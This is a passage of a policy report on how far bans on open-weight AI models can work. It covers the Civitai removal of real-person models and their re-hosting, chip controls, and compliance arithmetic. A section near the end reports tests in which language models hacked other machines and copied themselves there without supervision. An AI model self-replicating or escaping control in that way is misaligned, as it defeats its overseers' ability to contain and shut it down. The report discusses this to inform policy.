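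Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that the benefit may disappear if users have no monitored legal alternative. Without one, the authorities would probably see less of what users do, but the effect on risk is unproven. Suppose 1,000 people use a model through a cloud service that watches for misuse, and after a ban 900 give it up while 100 run it at home. There are now 900 fewer users, but the authorities can't see any of those who remain. Whether the public is safer depends on whether the cloud service had been catching the dangerous users.

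### Civitai's removal of models of real people

Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models, carried out one of the largest removals of AI models so far. Many of its files were LoRAs, small add-ons that change what a model produces. Someone could train one on pictures of an actress, and anyone who downloaded it could make new pictures of her, often sexual ones. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 models for imitating identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), a separate survey of 221,304 files on Civitai, found that 33,804 carried a flag for imitating a real person.

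Payment companies did more than any court to stop Civitai from hosting AI models of real people. Under pressure from them, Civitai first stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned models of real people, citing payment companies and new laws in the US and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least temporarily.

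Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But it had announced the policy before removing the files, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. They put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its old name, address or hash and linked to the new copy.

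Hugging Face could have caught many of these copies fairly easily by matching files against a list of hashes from Civitai. People could find the copies by hash, which suggests that nobody had altered the files. 404 Media's reporter found them with much the same information, in a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic. However, Hugging Face had no rule expressly prohibiting models of real people, and the copies were still up more than a week after the report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

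Deleted models were still circulating the following year. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts, starting in late January 2026, from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people exchange fake sexual images. The posts, and guides they linked to, led to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. One archive website held 98.7% of them. The original hosts, nearly always Civitai or Hugging Face, had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, so people could still download about 900 models after their deletion.

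These figures are evidence that models survived the ban, but they don't show whether people made fewer fake images after it. The copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, though people had probably saved others elsewhere. The 4chan study counted only models that somebody had linked to, so it missed any that had disappeared.

Many people no longer needed the deleted models. Of the 24,105 fake images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified, 56% targeted people who were not famous, compared with 5% in earlier research. Part of the difference is that one of the sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. But general open-weight models can also now work from a single photograph, so someone who wants to humiliate a classmate doesn't need a model trained on that classmate.

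### Controlling the chips

Gomes thinks governments should control AI through chips, because people can copy a file but not a chip, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. Most of the measures under discussion concern exports.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on an American running a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced chips | In force | None |
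| A ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China | Before Congress | None |
| Location checks on exported chips | Before Congress | None |
| Chips that slow down or stop unless someone renews their licence | Proposed by researchers and campaigners | None if the owner already has an ordinary chip |

The US still lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a generation older than Blackwell, to China case by case. On December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Sales rules limit how much computing power foreign operators have, and so how many large models they can run, but not which models they choose.

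The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. The options are inspections, statements from the companies that own the chips, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). To check by signal, a trusted server can send the chip a message and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light.

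The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not comment. Neither Foster nor the association is neutral, since he wants the bill to pass and the association wants to stop it.

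Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, quotes the bill that a House committee passed in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill covers chips that companies export or move within a foreign country, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require location checks. Rehman worries that owners could move smuggled chips before predictable inspections. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they would not stop a chip in an approved location from running a banned model.

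A renewable licence would come closer to an off switch for private hardware. A secure part of the chip would hold a licence that expires unless the owner gets a digitally signed renewal from an authority. The chip could check the signature offline, and would slow down or stop if no renewal came. The authority could then refuse to renew the licence of anyone it caught running a banned model.

To enforce a ban, a chip could inspect the models it loaded, but it would have to recognise altered copies and examine every job, much like a 3D printer that checks for gun parts. Gomes proposes starting with more modest rules, including regular check-ins and a way to tie the most capable models to approved machines. He also warns that a government could use such controls to shut down research or businesses it disliked, and wants several independent authorities to approve any shutdown.

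Most chips already in use would remain outside the licensing system, because their owners have no secure licensing part to install. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which took years but worked because all new production had to meet the new standard. Suppose a hypothetical country has a million ordinary chips, and each year owners retire 10% of the remaining ones and buy 500,000 licensed chips. After three years, only about a third of the country's chips would be ordinary, but those 729,000 chips could still run anything.

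### Firms and hobbyists

Firms have the most to lose from breaking a ban, and they would find a violation hardest to hide because so many staff and suppliers could report it. Most could also switch to another model without much trouble. Of the firms still running the banned model, some would be knowingly taking the risk, and others wouldn't know that a product they had bought contained a derivative of it. Firms that didn't know would probably not be committing a crime, but they would keep running the model until somebody told them.

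Hobbyists are harder to predict. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models. Members wanted privacy, control over their data and the freedom to experiment without paying for each use. Some resented the safety filters on commercial models, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members also complained that open models were generally less capable and that good hardware was expensive. Because forum members are enthusiasts, they may resist a ban more than the average person who once installed a model out of curiosity.

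### Criminals and operators abroad

A person who uses a model for fraud already risks prison for the fraud, so another offence adds little to the expected penalty. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have found open-weight models retrained specifically for malicious tasks. A new law is unlikely to make the people using these models delete them.

A ban could still affect criminals who depend on other people. On the 4chan board, most people who wanted fake images could not make them, so they posted requests that a small group fulfilled. The most prolific producer posted 780 items. Arresting a few such people could reduce the harm by much more than their share of deployments, at least until others replaced them. Cui and colleagues found that active producers also taught newcomers.

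MacCarthy considers operators abroad the real gap in a ban. A Frankfurt bank that runs the model legally in Germany has no reason to stop because Congress has banned it, unless the bank does business in the US. MacCarthy proposes cooperation, above all with China, and suggests making access to the American market depend on passing US safety tests. This could influence a developer that sells services to Americans, but it would have much less influence over a developer that gives its weights away, or over people who already have them.

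In July 2026, companies that publicly opposed broad restrictions sent Washington a letter asking it to avoid "premature restrictions" that would "drive innovation overseas", according to ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed it later. The concern is reasonable because if developers moved abroad, the government would lose influence over their future models as well as the banned one.

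### AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands on a computer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that anyone with downloaded weights can build them into an agent without the developer knowing. If the agent copied itself to other machines, each copy would be another deployment.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself, including its weights, on other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models did this in 2026 tests after breaking into the other machines themselves. The most capable models may still need specialised equipment and much more hardware than a typical hijacked computer has, which would limit where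 their copies could run.

Fines and prison can't directly deter an agent, but they can deter the people who build and launch it, or make a company more careful about letting one escape. The owner of a hijacked computer would normally not know a copy was there, so a possession offence would not apply to them. Stopping those copies would require computer security. Cloud companies, for example, can notice unexplained activity and shut the machine down. A ban could help indirectly by leaving fewer people with the weights, but someone could start again from a single remaining copy.

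### Counting what remains

A made-up example shows how much the mix of users matters. Suppose a banned model has 10,000 deployments. Firms run 6,000 and 95% of them comply, hobbyists run 3,000 and 60% comply, and criminals or foreign operators run 1,000 and 5% comply. If group *i* has *nᵢ* deployments and a share *cᵢ* of them comply, the number of residual deployments is

*R* = Σ *nᵢ*(1 − *cᵢ*)

The ban stops 5,700 + 1,800 + 50 = 7,550 deployments and leaves 2,450. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

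| Assumption | Firms left | Hobbyists left | Criminals and foreign operators left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 300 | 1,200 | 950 | 2,450 |
| 90% of hobbyists comply | 300 | 300 | 950 | 1,550 |
| 20% of hobbyists comply | 300 | 2,400 | 950 | 3,650 |
| 80% of firms comply | 1,200 | 1,200 | 950 | 3,350 |
| 50% of criminals and foreign operators comply | 300 | 1,200 | 500 | 2,000 |
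| All firms and hobbyists comply | 0 | 0 | 950 | 950 |

The compliance rate among hobbyists is the hardest to guess, and plausible values change the number of remaining deployments by more than 2,000. But even if every firm and hobbyist complied, 950 deployments would remain. Reducing that to 100 would require about 99.5% compliance from firms, 99% from hobbyists and 96% from criminals and foreign operators, which no government could expect.

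The ban also changes who runs the model. Criminals and foreign operators account for 10% of deployments before the ban and 39% after. If each of their deployments is 50 times as likely to cause serious harm as one run by a firm or a hobbyist, and a firm's deployment counts as one unit of risk, the total falls from 59,000 to 49,000. The ban would then remove about 76% of the deployments but only 17% of the risk. The factor of 50 is invented, and it is too high for a foreign operator like the bank in Frankfurt, but with any factor above 1, risk would fall by a smaller percentage than deployments.

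These totals also describe only one point in time. If the remaining users passed on copies and the number of deployments grew by 10% a month, 2,450 would become about 7,700 within a year. The number could just as easily shrink as people moved on to newer models.

### Switching to a model that is still legal

People who give up the banned model may replace it with one that can do the same things. If the operators of 80% of the 7,550 stopped deployments switched to an equally capable open-weight model, 6,040 deployments would continue. Together with the 2,450 still running the banned model despite the ban, that would leave 8,490 of the original 10,000, a reduction of only 15%.

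Switching to another model would be fine if the government had banned the first one for a flaw of its own, such as a hidden way for outsiders to control it, but would defeat the ban's purpose if the government was worried about what any model that capable could do. The government could ban the replacements too, but it would have to keep testing new models and adding them to the list of banned ones.

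If the US banned every Chinese model, Americans could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1. On December 3, Raschka placed Ergo 177 days behind the leading closed models, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By that measure, switching would set a user back by about three months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla got a similar figure, about 4.4 months, by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

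Ergo is also too large for an ordinary home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models a gaming card can run are 6 to 12 months behind the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as the best closed model of early September 2026. If the estimate still holds, a gaming card will be able to run a comparable model between March and September 2027, even if Kimi K3.1 Pro has been illegal since its release.
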